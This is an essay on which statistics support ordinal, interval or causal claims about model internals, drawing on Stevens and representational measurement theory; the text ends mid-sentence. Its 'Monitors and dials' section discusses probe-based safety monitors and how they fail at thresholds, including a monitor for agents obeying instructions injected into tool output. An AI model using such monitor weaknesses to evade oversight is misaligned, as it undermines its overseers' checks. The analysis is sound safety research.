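# Which summary statistics support ordinal, interval or causal claims about the internals of AI models

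## What it means to say that a component encodes an ordering

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Researchers often report that part of a network "encodes" a quantity, such as a size, a date or a rank, and their evidence is often a single statistic. But "encodes" is a loose word. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, use it to mean only that one can easily extract the quantity from that part. Harding's criteria for representation, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), also require the system to use the information to perform its task. There can be strong evidence that a quantity is easy to extract even when the system does not use it.

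### Inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its results to what is already there:

$$x^{\text{next}} = x + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The layers take their input from the stream and add their output to it, but the stream itself does no processing. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token.

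Several attention heads work in parallel to produce the attention output. Each head takes information from the vector at one token and adds it to the vector at another. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes the feed-forward part as working on each position separately and consisting of neurons that each produce one number. Suppose someone asks a model what year Karl Popper was born. The name does not contain the answer, 1902, so the model has to supply it from training. In a simplified picture, neurons in the early layers add information about the date to the vector at "Popper", and a head in a later layer carries it to the position where the answer appears.

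A component is any part of the network that someone makes a claim about, and its activation is the vector it produces for a given input. In Llama 2 13B, one of the models that Heinzerling and Inui studied, a residual-stream activation has 5,120 coordinates. No single coordinate is special, because rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions. Given a direction $u$ of length one and an activation $h$, the readout is the number $u \cdot h$, the activation's position along that direction. Along a birth-year direction, people born later would have larger readouts.

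To find such a direction, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts a property of the input from activations. A linear probe predicts $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$, and they test it on people it did not see in training. A common score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2},$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average year every time. Heinzerling and Inui reached an R² of 0.91 for the birth years that Llama 2 13B gave in its answers, using a summary of the activations with only seven dimensions.

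A probe doesn't change the model, whereas ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the model then gets birth years wrong, it needed the component, but not necessarily for information about birth years, because the same activation may also carry the language of the prompt or the fact that it is a question. Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving an activation, and pasting it into a second run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the activation is related to the landmark, because the prompts are otherwise identical. For birth years, the two prompts would ask the same question about different people.

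Steering uses a single prompt. The experimenter adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha u$, and observes how the output changes as $\alpha$ grows. If steering along a birth-year direction works as intended, the model should give later and later birth years for Popper.

### Five claims in one sentence

"This component encodes birth year" may mean any of the following.

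1. One can read the year from the component.
2. The readout keeps the order of the years.
3. The readout keeps their spacing, so that twenty years always come to the same distance.
4. The model uses the readout.
5. The model's answer moves in order when an experimenter moves the readout.

The second claim is ordinal and the third is interval, terms that come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of measurement scales. The last two are causal. The invented components below show how some of these claims can be true while others are false. In each example, everyone born in the same year produces the same readout.

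| Component | Readout for people born in 1900, 1920, 1940, 1960, 1980 | Model's answer about a person born in 1940, with the readout set to each of those values in turn |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 | 1940 every time |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 10, 30 | 1940 every time |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1940 every time |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1960, 1900, 1940, 1980, 1920 |
| E | 1, 2, 3, 10, 30 | 1900, 1920, 1940, 1960, 1980 |

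With component A, a lookup table recovers the year of any new person without error, so the first claim holds. The second fails because the readout puts only six of the ten pairs of years in the right order. A straight line through these numbers is nearly useless for predicting the year, so whether A counts as readable depends on the kind of probe allowed. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) accordingly defines decodability relative to a family of probes and an error tolerance, while encoding requires only some statistical dependence between the activation and the quantity. The probes must be limited in some way because, as Heinzerling and Inui observe, if different prompts always give different activations, anything that can be extracted from the prompt can also be extracted from the activation. A probe flexible enough to map the name "Karl Popper" to 1902 would succeed even on a network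 that had never learned a date.

Component B keeps the order perfectly, but a twenty-year gap corresponds to one unit at the early end and twenty units at the late end. A straight line fitted to these five points still has an R² of 0.74, so very unevenly spaced values can have a fairly good linear fit.

Component C has perfect spacing, but the model does not use it. Something close to this happens in real networks. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count simple shapes, from one to ten, until it made no mistakes. In the final layers, a probe on the shapes' positions recovered the count more than 90 percent of the time, yet pasting in activations from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, a probe on the same positions recovered little about the count, but pasting in activations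 did change the answer. For example, when they pasted one square's activation from a two-object image onto the same square in a one-object image, the model answered "two".

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate this gap in *Position* with refusal, a model's declining of a harmful request. If activations at a layer predict refusal, we can say that refusal is decodable there, but not yet that the layer computes it. An unchanged answer after an intervention is weaker evidence than a changed one. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that when an experimenter disables a head, backup heads can take over its function, making it seem that the disabled head had no role.

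The model's answer does depend on component D's readout, so the fourth claim holds, but raising the readout does not raise the year. Perhaps other parts of the network still carry 1940, and the mismatch makes the answer erratic. An ablation study would report a large effect for D without showing that raising the readout fails to raise the year. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe this distinction as one between causal relevance, meaning that changing a component changes behaviour, and causal role, meaning what the component contributes to the computation.

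B and E have identical readouts, as do C and D, so no statistic calculated from readouts and birth years can distinguish the members of either pair. Only the last column distinguishes them, and filling it in requires an experiment on the model.

Other papers divide the meaning of "encodes" differently. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews philosophy, neuroscience and computer science and separates four aspects: a state carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, its format is usable, and the system actually uses it. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses three notions, and the middle one, strong decodability, is a useful addition to the first claim above. A quantity is strongly decodable if the probe still gives the right value after someone changes the inputs on which the quantity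 depends. The paper's own first probe failed that test. It read a robot's progress through a task with an R² of 0.95, but its output hardly changed when the researchers changed the object in the instruction from, say, a pear to an apple. It was probably following the camera images alone. Neither scheme has separate categories for order and spacing.

### Why spacing and use are separate questions

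The first three claims are roughly in order of strength, since a readout that keeps spacing also keeps order. The fifth claim likewise implies the fourth. But neither the third nor the fourth implies the other, because component E has a causal effect but is only ordinal, and component C is evenly spaced but has no causal effect.

This is partly because a model can answer "Was X born before Y?" from only the sign of the difference between two readouts. Cubing every readout would leave the answers unchanged. For questions of this kind, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, found five directions that together predicted birth years with an R² above 0.8. When they shifted the second person's activation along the first of these directions, the yes-or-no answer flipped more often than after a shift in a random direction. The effect was confined to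 roughly the first half of the layers. This is evidence that the model uses the direction, but not evidence about spacing. It also does not fully support the fifth claim, because their measure counted every changed answer, whether or not it changed in the direction expected from the shift.

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, shows how even spacing can come from weight decay, a penalty on large weights, when the task requires only an order. He trained very small transformers on a hidden ranking, giving them only comparisons between neighbours. In his idealised model, each item $i$ has a score $s_i$, and the task requires only that neighbouring scores differ by at least some margin, $s_{i+1} - s_i \geq \gamma$. Infinitely many arrangements satisfy this, including very uneven ones, but weight decay favours the one with the smallest sum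 of squares, in which every gap equals $\gamma$. In the trained networks, however, the gaps were uneven, with the middle ranks bunched together and the ends stretched. Singh attributes this to the end items taking part in only one comparison each, but his optimisation problem already contains that asymmetry and still yields equal gaps, so the stretching remains unexplained.

Another reason an accurate probe may be a poor guide to steering is that its weights can reflect the need to cancel out noise. Suppose activations have two coordinates, where the first is the birth year plus some disturbance and the second is the disturbance alone. The best linear probe subtracts the second from the first and recovers the year exactly. But a later birth year changes only the first coordinate, while steering along the probe's weights would also lower the second. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same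 Directions* (2026) gives the general form for two groups, such as people born before and after 1940. The difference between their average activations is $\Delta\mu$, while the best linear separator is $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary within each group. The two coincide only in special cases.

Probes also pick up directions that have little effect later in the network. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that confining probes to directions with a large downstream effect lowers median accuracy only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent and substantially improves steering.

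### Monitors and dials

These distinctions matter in practice because developers already act on readouts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that score requests to Google's Gemini models for signs of cyberattack. A score above a threshold can trigger a safeguard. Such a monitor can work even if the model itself doesn't use the readout. If the monitor only checks the threshold, the spacing between scores doesn't matter either, because rescaling the scores and the threshold together in any way that preserves their order produces the same alarms.

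Arithmetic on the scores depends on their spacing as well as their order. With component B, the average readout for two people born in 1900 and 1980 is 15.5, which is what we would expect for someone born after 1960, although their average birth year is 1940. The simplest probes that Kramár and colleagues tested also depend on spacing, because they average a score over all the tokens of a request. Taking the highest score would require only order. The robot monitor of Bhardwaj and colleagues depends on spacing too, because it calculates the difference between the progress that the probe reads and the progress expected for the elapsed time, and raises an alarm when that difference grows too large. The monitor performed competitively with existing detectors, even though steering along the same probe direction failed to change the robot's actions as intended.

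A monitor's scores can also order cases well on average and still fail at a particular threshold. The usual measure of a monitor is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case outscores a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Suppose that every harmful case outscores the same 94 of 100 harmless cases but scores below the other six. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that permits five false alarms catches no harmful cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result for a monitor used to detect when an AI agent obeyed malicious instructions planted in its tools' output. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold fixed in advance for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it detected none of 38 positive cases. Part of the discrepancy arose because the AUROC treated each attempt at a task separately, while the alarm rate used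 the highest score among several attempts. The sample was also slightly smaller than the minimum of 40 positive cases that Gao had set.

Anyone who wants to use a component to adjust a behaviour by degrees needs the fifth claim to hold over the whole range of adjustment they plan to use. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that, as steering strength grew, the trait in question typically became more pronounced, peaked at low to moderate strength and then faded, while the coherence of the text fell throughout. A probe's accuracy is little help in predicting such failures. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), steering along a direction for deference with an R² of 0.737 adjusted the behaviour by degrees until the output collapsed at high strength. A direction for risk calibration had a higher R², 0.795, but steering along it only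 suppressed the model's habit of asking the user, and no other behaviour replaced it. Steering can also move the output the right way but unevenly. When Heinzerling and Inui moved along their directions in equal steps, the model's answers changed in jumps and plateaus.

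## Scale types and the rule of invariance

The terms "ordinal" and "interval" come from an argument about whether sensations can be measured. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physical scientists and psychologists to consider the question. Their test case was the sone scale, which assigns numbers to how loud a tone seems. One member held that a law relating sensation to the strength of a stimulus was meaningless until someone could say what it means to add two sensations. After seven years the committee still disagreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that measuring is just assigning numerals to things by a rule, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale, not all of which involve addition.

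He classified scales by their permissible transformations, the changes one can make to the numbers without losing anything they represent.

| Scale | What the measurer can determine | Permissible transformations | Statistics that become appropriate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two items are equal | Any one-to-one substitution | Number of cases, mode, contingency correlation | Numbers of football players |
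| Ordinal | Which of two items is greater | Any increasing function | Median, percentiles | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Whether two differences are equal | $x' = ax + b$, with $a > 0$ | Mean, standard deviation, rank-order and product-moment correlation | Celsius temperature, calendar dates |
| Ratio | Whether two ratios are equal | $x' = ax$, with $a > 0$ | Coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) | Length, weight |

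Scales further down the table let the measurer determine more and use more statistics, but they permit fewer transformations. Stevens considers a statistic appropriate for a scale if it is invariant under the transformations that scale permits.

If three people have readouts of 4, 5 and 6, the middle person is at both the median and the mean. If we cube the readouts, they become 64, 125 and 216. The same person is still at the median, but the mean is now 135, which matches no one's readout. If we instead double the original readouts and add 3, they become 11, 13 and 15, and the middle person is again at both the median and the mean. So the median suits an ordinal scale, while the mean needs at least an interval scale. With an even number of people, however, the median is usually calculated by averaging the two middle values, and that average depends on the spacing between values. Stevens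 objected to linear interpolation between percentiles for the same reason. He classed rank-order correlation as an interval statistic because he thought it assumed equal steps between ranks, and statisticians have argued over his rule ever since.

Stevens also gave a test for identifying a scale's type, which is to change the numbers and see whether they still serve their purpose. If they do after adding a constant, the scale is not a ratio scale. If they do after squaring or cubing, it isn't an interval scale either, and if they do after swapping any two values, it is only nominal. Cubing is the safer test for readouts because a position along a direction can be negative, and squaring can change the order when some values are negative. For example, −5 is less than 4, but its square, 25, is more than 16.

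Applying the test requires deciding which facts the numbers are supposed to represent, and Stevens gave no general way to state those facts.

### Objects, relations and a mapping

The representational theory of measurement starts from the facts and works towards the numbers. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, treats the work of David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky as its major statement. The theory has three ingredients. An empirical relational system is a set of objects together with relations that someone can observe among them. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, give as an example the set of living people with the relation "was born before". A numerical relational system is a set of numbers with relations of its own, such as "is less than". The third ingredient is a mapping $\varphi$ that gives each object a number and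 preserves the relations:

$$a \text{ was born before } b \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \varphi(a) < \varphi(b).$$

Mathematicians call such a mapping a homomorphism. Suppes and Zinnes reserve the word "scale" for all three ingredients together.

A measurement theorist then has to prove two theorems. The representation theorem gives axioms (conditions on the empirical relations) under which such a mapping exists. The uniqueness theorem describes how any two such mappings differ. The permissible transformations are those that turn one such mapping into another, so one can prove the entries in the third column of Stevens's table.

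For an ordinal scale, the objects have to form a weak order. Write $a \succsim b$ for "$a$ was born no earlier than $b$". Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, state the two axioms:

- Transitivity: if $a \succsim b$ and $b \succsim c$, then $a \succsim c$.
- Connectedness: for any $a$ and $b$, either $a \succsim b$ or $b \succsim a$, or both.

When both hold, $a$ and $b$ are tied. The order is "weak" because it allows ties between different people.

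These axioms are sufficient for a finite set, and the proof constructs the numbers. We group tied people together and let $\varphi(a)$ be the number of groups at or below $a$'s own. If $a \succsim b$, then by transitivity every group counted for $b$ is also counted for $a$, so $\varphi(a) \geq \varphi(b)$. If $a \succsim b$ is false, then $b \succsim a$ by connectedness, and $b$'s own group is counted for $b$ but not for $a$, so $\varphi(b) > \varphi(a)$.

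The mapping is unique up to an increasing function. Suppose $\varphi'$ also preserves the order, and let $f$ take each $\varphi(a)$ to $\varphi'(a)$. Tied people share a number under both mappings, so $f$ gives one value for each input. Both mappings follow the same order, so $f$ is increasing. Conversely, applying any increasing function to $\varphi$ gives another mapping that preserves the order. Order alone therefore gives an ordinal scale and nothing stronger.

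An infinite set must also have a finite or countable subset that is dense in the order (Luce and Narens, 1981), which roughly means a listable set of objects that separates the others. Without one, there may be no way to assign numbers that preserve the order. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of pairs of real numbers ordered by the first number and then by the second. Researchers test a network on a finite list of inputs, so they don't need this condition.

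### How joining rods narrows the choice

Hand illustrates the theory with rigid rods. When two rods lie side by side with their left ends together, the one that extends further to the right is longer. If we can only compare a short, a medium and a long rod in this way, we may number them 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 4 and 9, or 1, 2 and 50. All three numberings preserve everything we have observed.

Now allow a second operation, joining two rods end to end in a straight line. Suppose two copies of the short rod match the medium one, and the short and medium rods together match the long one. We would like addition to stand for joining:

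$$\varphi(a \circ b) = \varphi(a) + \varphi(b),$$

where $a \circ b$ is the joined pair. The numbering 1, 2, 3 still works, and so does 10, 20, 30. But 1, 4, 9 fails, because $1 + 4 \neq 9$. So does 2, 3, 4, which shows that we can no longer add a constant. In general, if $\varphi$ and $f(\varphi)$ both preserve order and joining, then $f$ must be increasing and must satisfy $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$. When the rods come in every length, the only such functions are $f(x) = \alpha x$ with $\alpha > 0$. Adding one relation has turned an ordinal scale into a ratio scale, although the rods are the same.

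Joining rods in a different way gives different numbers. Hand describes placing two rods at right angles and taking the rod that completes the triangle as their combination. By Pythagoras, rods that we would usually call 3 and 4 now combine to make 5. If we want addition to represent this operation, we have to number the rods 9, 16 and 25, the squares of their usual lengths. A ruler marked in squares would be legitimate and would describe the same rods by another relation. We could also join the rods end to end in a straight line and represent this by multiplication, which would make the numbers exponentials of the usual lengths. So the choice of numerical relations is partly a convention, and the permissible transformations depend on that choice.

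An interval scale requires more than putting things in order, but it doesn't require joining them together. It typically requires comparing differences, such as whether the gap between two people's birth dates is larger than the gap between two others', though there are less direct ways to build one.

### Statements rather than statistics

Stevens spoke of invariant statistics, but even the mean of a set of lengths changes in value when we switch from inches to centimetres. Hand therefore follows Ernest Adams and colleagues, who in 1965 applied the criterion to statements. A statement is meaningful relative to a scale if no permissible transformation of the scale changes whether the statement is true.

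For example, if one group of people has readouts 1, 3 and 8 and another has readouts 4, 5 and 6, the means are 4 and 5, and the second group's is higher. Cubing the readouts preserves their order but changes the means to 180 and 135, so the first group's is now higher. "The second group has the higher mean" is therefore not meaningful if the scale is only ordinal. "The second group has the higher median" is meaningful, because the medians go from 3 and 5 to 27 and 125. On an interval scale the comparison of means is meaningful too, because the means become $4a + b$ and $5a + b$, with $a$ positive.

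A statistic that is permissible on a scale can still appear in statements that are not meaningful. On an interval scale, the statement that two means add up to a third is not meaningful, because adding $b$ to every value adds $2b$ to one side and only $b$ to the other. On a ratio scale that statement is meaningful, but the statement that the product of two means equals a third is not.

For other data, a comparison of means holds under every increasing transformation. If the second group is instead 2, 4 and 9, each of its members, taken in order, exceeds the corresponding member of the first group, so its mean stays higher whatever increasing function we apply. Hand notes that such a comparison is invariant even though nothing in an ordinal system corresponds to adding readouts. Someone comparing average activations can easily check whether the sorted values of two groups follow this pattern.

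Luce and Narens point out that derivatives are not invariant on an ordinal scale, so an ordinal scale does not support claims about rates of change. Component B's readouts are 1, 2, 3, 10 and 30 for people born in 1900, 1920, 1940, 1960 and 1980. These numbers are more sensitive to recent years. But if we claim only that B keeps the order of the years, the extra sensitivity is not part of what B represents, because the readouts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would have represented that order equally well.

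### What the relations are in a network

The claim "this component encodes birth year" is about how a readout from the network relates to something else. The readout's scale type therefore depends on what the objects are and which relations among them we have in mind. This holds even though a network's activations are exact numbers, at least to the precision of the hardware, and a readout of 3.2 is numerically twice a readout of 1.6.

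Birth year has a scale that doesn't depend on the network. Calendar dates are Stevens's own example of an interval scale, because a calendar's starting point is a convention. Other attributes may have less structure, and how much they have can depend on how they are measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* observe that scratch tests only order minerals by hardness, while other tests put hardness on a ratio scale. If researchers have only ranked prompts by politeness, no statistic can establish that a readout preserves the spacing between their levels of politeness, because a ranking doesn't define any spacing.

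Whether the readout measures birth year is a separate question. Here the objects are people, the observed relation is who was born before whom, and the mapping takes each person to the number $u \cdot h$. The ordinal claim is that this mapping preserves the relation "born before", and the interval claim is that it also preserves comparisons between gaps between birth years. Component B satisfies only the ordinal claim.

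Hand discusses a similar case, measuring an animal's hunger by how much food it eats. The amount of food is on a ratio scale, with a true zero and meaningful ratios. But its logarithm would measure hunger just as well, so the amount is at best an ordinal measure of hunger. Similarly, the stored number in a readout has a zero and a unit, but these may have nothing to do with birth years.

A readout can track birth year even if the model's later layers don't use that information. To find which relations the model uses, we have to look at its behaviour. We could keep people as the objects and take the model's answers to "Was X born before Y?" as the observed relation, whether or not they are correct.

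The model may then fail to meet the weak-order axioms. Suppose it answers that Popper was born before Arendt, Arendt before Turing, and Turing before Popper. No assignment of numbers can reproduce that circle, so no readout, however well it tracks the true dates, can represent this model's ordering. With three people and a definite answer for each pair, two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circles, so a model that guessed at random would produce one a quarter of the time. Connectedness fails if the model declines to compare some pair. Ties can also violate the axioms. Suppes and Zinnes describe a listener who judges one tone as loud as a second, and the second as loud as a third, but finds the first definitely louder than the third. A model that cannot distinguish the birth dates of people born a few months apart could behave the same way. For such cases, Suppes and Zinnes set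 out a weaker structure, the semiorder, in which only differences above some threshold are noticeable.

Even a consistent set of answers describes the model as a whole, and the answers may come from a component other than the readout being studied. Linking them to that readout requires an intervention.

It may seem that the network's own arithmetic settles the matter. Suppose a later layer uses the readout $r$ only by computing $z = wr + c$. If we replaced $r$ with $r' = ar + b$, we could recover exactly the same $z$ by changing the weights:

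$$z = \frac{w}{a}\,r' + \left(c - \frac{wb}{a}\right).$$

The zero and the unit of a readout are therefore arbitrary even within the network, leaving aside the normalisation that most transformers apply before each layer. We could not absorb cubing in this way. In one sense, then, readouts are on an interval scale, because the layer's output depends on the differences between them. But those differences need not match differences between years, since the model uses component E's readouts, which are as unevenly spaced as B's.

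Cubing the readouts in a running model while leaving the weights alone also wouldn't show whether the layer uses only their order. Suppose the layer only checks whether the readout exceeds 4. Cubing would raise a person's readout from 2 to 8, moving it from below the threshold to above it. The answer would change even though the layer uses only order. A fair test would have to transform the threshold along with the readout.

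### Why the stored numbers do not settle the scale type

Suppes and Zinnes point out that one cannot determine the type of a scale from the numerical assignment alone, without also knowing the empirical and numerical relations. They illustrate this with a spring scale for weighing. The maker hangs two known weights on it, marks where the pointer stops, and divides the space between the marks into equal steps. The equal steps do not make weight a ratio scale, since the maker could use an uneven spring and uneven steps and get equally good readings. Conversely, if we could only order objects by mass, and knew only that heavier objects stretched the spring further, the same equal steps would give an ordinal scale, and neither inspecting the dial nor watching the calibration would reveal the difference.

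Training a linear probe is a calibration of much the same kind. The fitted line converts readouts into years, and the result looks like a date. Fitting a line to component B by least squares gives these outputs:

| True birth year | Readout of B | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1 | 1922 |
| 1920 | 2 | 1924 |
| 1940 | 3 | 1926 |
| 1960 | 10 | 1942 |
| 1980 | 30 | 1986 |

The outputs are in years, but a difference of twenty years comes out as about two years at one end of the range and about forty-five at the other, so only the order of the outputs is reliable. Calibration changed the zero and the unit, which were arbitrary anyway, but left the spacing as uneven as before.

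An unvalidated instrument can still be useful. Suppes and Zinnes allow that predicting success at college may justify using a mental test, even if no one can say what relation its scores preserve. The threshold monitors described earlier have the same kind of justification.

### Declaring the relations

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that AI researchers state four things with every measurement claim: the empirical system, the numerical system, the mapping between them, and the transformations that leave the claim's content unchanged. He illustrates Stevens's four scale types with AI examples. Architecture names are nominal, leaderboard positions are ordinal, a capability score from a statistical model of test items could be interval, and training time is on a ratio scale.

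The proposal is an outline, and most of its examples concern whole systems. Its main empirical relation is "is at least as capable as", which Perrier recognises may not be connected, since one system can be better at some tasks and worse at others. He discusses internals briefly, counting reading a network's weights as direct measurement but adding that their significance for behaviour may be unclear without further interpretation. He leaves the question of how such quantities relate to learned representations to future work, and does not say what the objects or the relations would be for a neuron or a direction.

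His format does carry over, however. For birth year, the mapping from a person to $u \cdot h$ is the same for every claim, while the other three declarations vary.

| Claim about the readout | Objects and observed relations | Relations among the numbers | Permissible transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps the order of birth years | People, and who was born before whom | Which readout is smaller | Any increasing function |
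| It keeps their spacing | People, and which of two gaps in years is larger | Which of two differences in readout is larger | $ax + b$ with $a > 0$, given enough evenly spaced people |
| It keeps the model's own ordering | People, and whom the model says was born first | Which readout is smaller | Any increasing function |

If the objects being measured are people, a model's activation for the same person still differs from prompt to prompt. Popper therefore has no single readout unless we fix the prompt or average over several, and averaging already assumes that differences between readouts are meaningful. If the objects are prompts instead, two prompts about Popper are tied in birth year and should have exactly equal readouts, but in practice they won't.

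A homomorphism must also preserve the relation without exception. A thousand people born at different times form 499,500 pairs, and a single pair in the wrong order makes the ordinal claim false as stated. Hand remarks that a mismatch between theory and observation can come from a wrong theory, from measurement error or, probably more often, from both. With real activations, it is therefore more useful to ask how closely a readout preserves the relation, which requires a statistic that measures degrees of agreement.

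## Whether the scale type limits which statistics may be used

Stevens thought that the scale type should decide which statistics a researcher uses, and his rule spread quickly. Textbooks printed charts of the "appropriate" test for each kind of data. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) complained in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that some statistical software would not run an analysis that the declared scale type did not allow. If a researcher had shown only that a readout keeps the order of birth years, the rule would forbid averaging the readouts or fitting a straight line to them, as a linear probe does.

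### Stevens's argument

The reasoning has three steps.

1. The numbers on a scale are partly arbitrary, because other numbers would have represented the same observations equally well.
2. A scientific conclusion should not depend on an arbitrary choice.
3. Researchers should therefore use only statistics whose results are invariant under every permissible transformation.

Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, shows how the result of a t-test on ordinal data can depend on the numbers used to code the answers. In the example, four people say how satisfied they are with life. The two with pets answer "very satisfied" and "moderately satisfied", and the two without pets answer "moderately dissatisfied" and "very dissatisfied". If we code the answers as 4, 3, 2 and 1, a t-test comparing the group means gives a p-value of 0.106, which is not significant. If we code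 them as 1002, 1000, 1 and 0, the order is the same but the p-value falls below 0.001. The Mann–Whitney test, which uses only ranks, gives a p-value of 0.33 with either coding.

Luce defended the rule in 1959 by warning that otherwise "our substantive conclusions will depend on which arbitrary representation we have used" (quoted in Velleman and Wilkinson).

### Are the numbers arbitrary?

Step 1 assumes that the data have a scale type before anyone asks a question about them. Velleman and Wilkinson deny this. Their best example is a raffle at a statisticians' reception, where guests received tickets numbered from 1 on arrival and the winning number was 126. One guest checked whether her ticket matched, which treats the number as a name. She then doubted that 126 people were there, which treats it as a count. Another guest, holding ticket 56, concluded that he had arrived too early to win,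 which uses only order. With data on how fast people arrived, he could have used the gap of 70 tickets to estimate how much too early he was. The number of cylinders in a car's engine can also be a category in one analysis and a quantity to average in another.

Lord's example is sound, but it is a stronger objection to Stevens's charts than to measurement theory. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, reply that in the representational theory the scale type already depends on which property the numbers are meant to represent, so one set of numbers can have several types. Hand prefers to fix the type by the observed relations and to say that some questions use only part of them. For example, checking which of two sticks is longer uses only the order of their lengths, but that doesn't make length an ordinal scale. On either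 view, a researcher has to name the property before calling a readout "ordinal".

Velleman and Wilkinson also report a different objection from the statistician John Tukey, that real measurements often fall between the scale types. An instrument with small calibration errors that vary along its range doesn't give a true interval scale, but treating its readings only as ranks would discard most of their information. With ranks alone, we could not even ask whether two populations are equally variable.

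Suppose that the readouts for people born in 1900, 1920, 1940, 1960 and 1980 are 1, 2.1, 2.9, 4 and 5.1. The steps are not quite equal, so strictly the readout preserves only the order. Yet the average of the readouts for 1900 and 1980 is 3.05, close to the 2.9 for 1940. At about twenty years per unit, the error is three years. For component B, whose readouts are 1, 2, 3, 10 and 30, the same average is 15.5, which is past the readout for 1960. Labelling both readouts "ordinal" hides this difference, which matters to anyone who wants to use them.

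In a 1984 defense of measurement theory, the psychologists Townsend and Ashby insisted that no statement can be almost meaningful. This is compatible with Tukey's point, because a claim about approximate spacing can be fully meaningful if it includes the tolerance. For the readouts above, "the steps are equal" is false, but "the largest step is less than one and a half times the smallest" is true, and it remains true if we multiply every readout by the same positive number and add a constant.

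Joel Michell, another psychologist, questioned step 1 from the opposite direction. Hand describes Michell's account of the classical theory of measurement, in which measuring means discovering how much of a quantity something has. The claim that an attribute is a quantity is then a scientific hypothesis, and a preference rating that shows only order may be a poor, nonlinear measure of an evenly spaced quantity. Component B might likewise be a distorted measure of an evenly spaced quantity elsewhere in the network, but anyone who claims this needs evidence beyond the stored readouts.

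### Must a conclusion survive recoding?

Williams notes that researchers may not want their results to hold under every permissible coding. Someone who codes satisfaction from 1 to 4 may not care what the results would be with codes of 1002, 1000, 1 and 0. Researchers who generalise from a sample to a population don't always claim that their results also hold under other coding rules.

Louis Guttman went further in 1977, writing that "permission is not required in data analysis". In his view, what an analyst needs is a loss function, a rule that assigns a penalty to each error. The choice of loss determines whether the analysis treats the data as ordered or as numerical. For example, here are the rounded outputs of the linear probe on component B beside those of an invented second probe:

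| True birth year | Linear probe on B | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1922 | 1911 |
| 1920 | 1924 | 1909 |
| 1940 | 1926 | 1941 |
| 1960 | 1942 | 1961 |
| 1980 | 1986 | 1979 |

If the loss is the sum of squared errors in years, the second probe does better, with a loss of 245 against about 1,050 for the probe on B. If the loss is the number of pairs in the wrong order, the probe on B does better, because it makes no mistakes and the second probe swaps 1900 and 1920. Both losses are equally permissible. Someone estimating ages would choose squared error, and someone sorting a list would count the pairs in the wrong order.

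Guttman's advice works well when the aim is to predict something, but it is less helpful when the numbers stand for something else that the researcher wants to describe. *Measured Inference* (Mayo-Wilson, 2025) discusses Geoffrey Loftus's 1978 criticism of memory experiments. Suppose the share of letters that people recall falls more steeply after a delay in one condition than in a second. This doesn't establish that people forget faster in the first condition, because if recall rises with the strength of a memory along a curve, memory strength could have fallen faster in the second. A straight-line relation between the two would rule this out, but the experiment gives no evidence of one. The problem disappears only if we care about the recall rates themselves, perhaps because they predict performance on other tasks.

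Mayo-Wilson therefore separates statistical hypotheses, which concern the distribution of the data in a particular experiment, from research hypotheses, which extend beyond that experiment. Step 2 is too strong for statistical hypotheses. It is hard to reject for a research hypothesis about something underlying the numbers, because we learn nothing about that thing from an arbitrary coding.

### The football numbers

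The most famous attack on step 3 is Lord (1953), *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, a two-page story about a retired professor who runs a vending machine that sells cloth numbers for football shirts. The numbers only identify players, so they are nominal. The freshmen buy 1,600 numbers, and the sophomores laugh at the freshmen because the numbers are so low, which raises the question of whether someone tampered with the machine.

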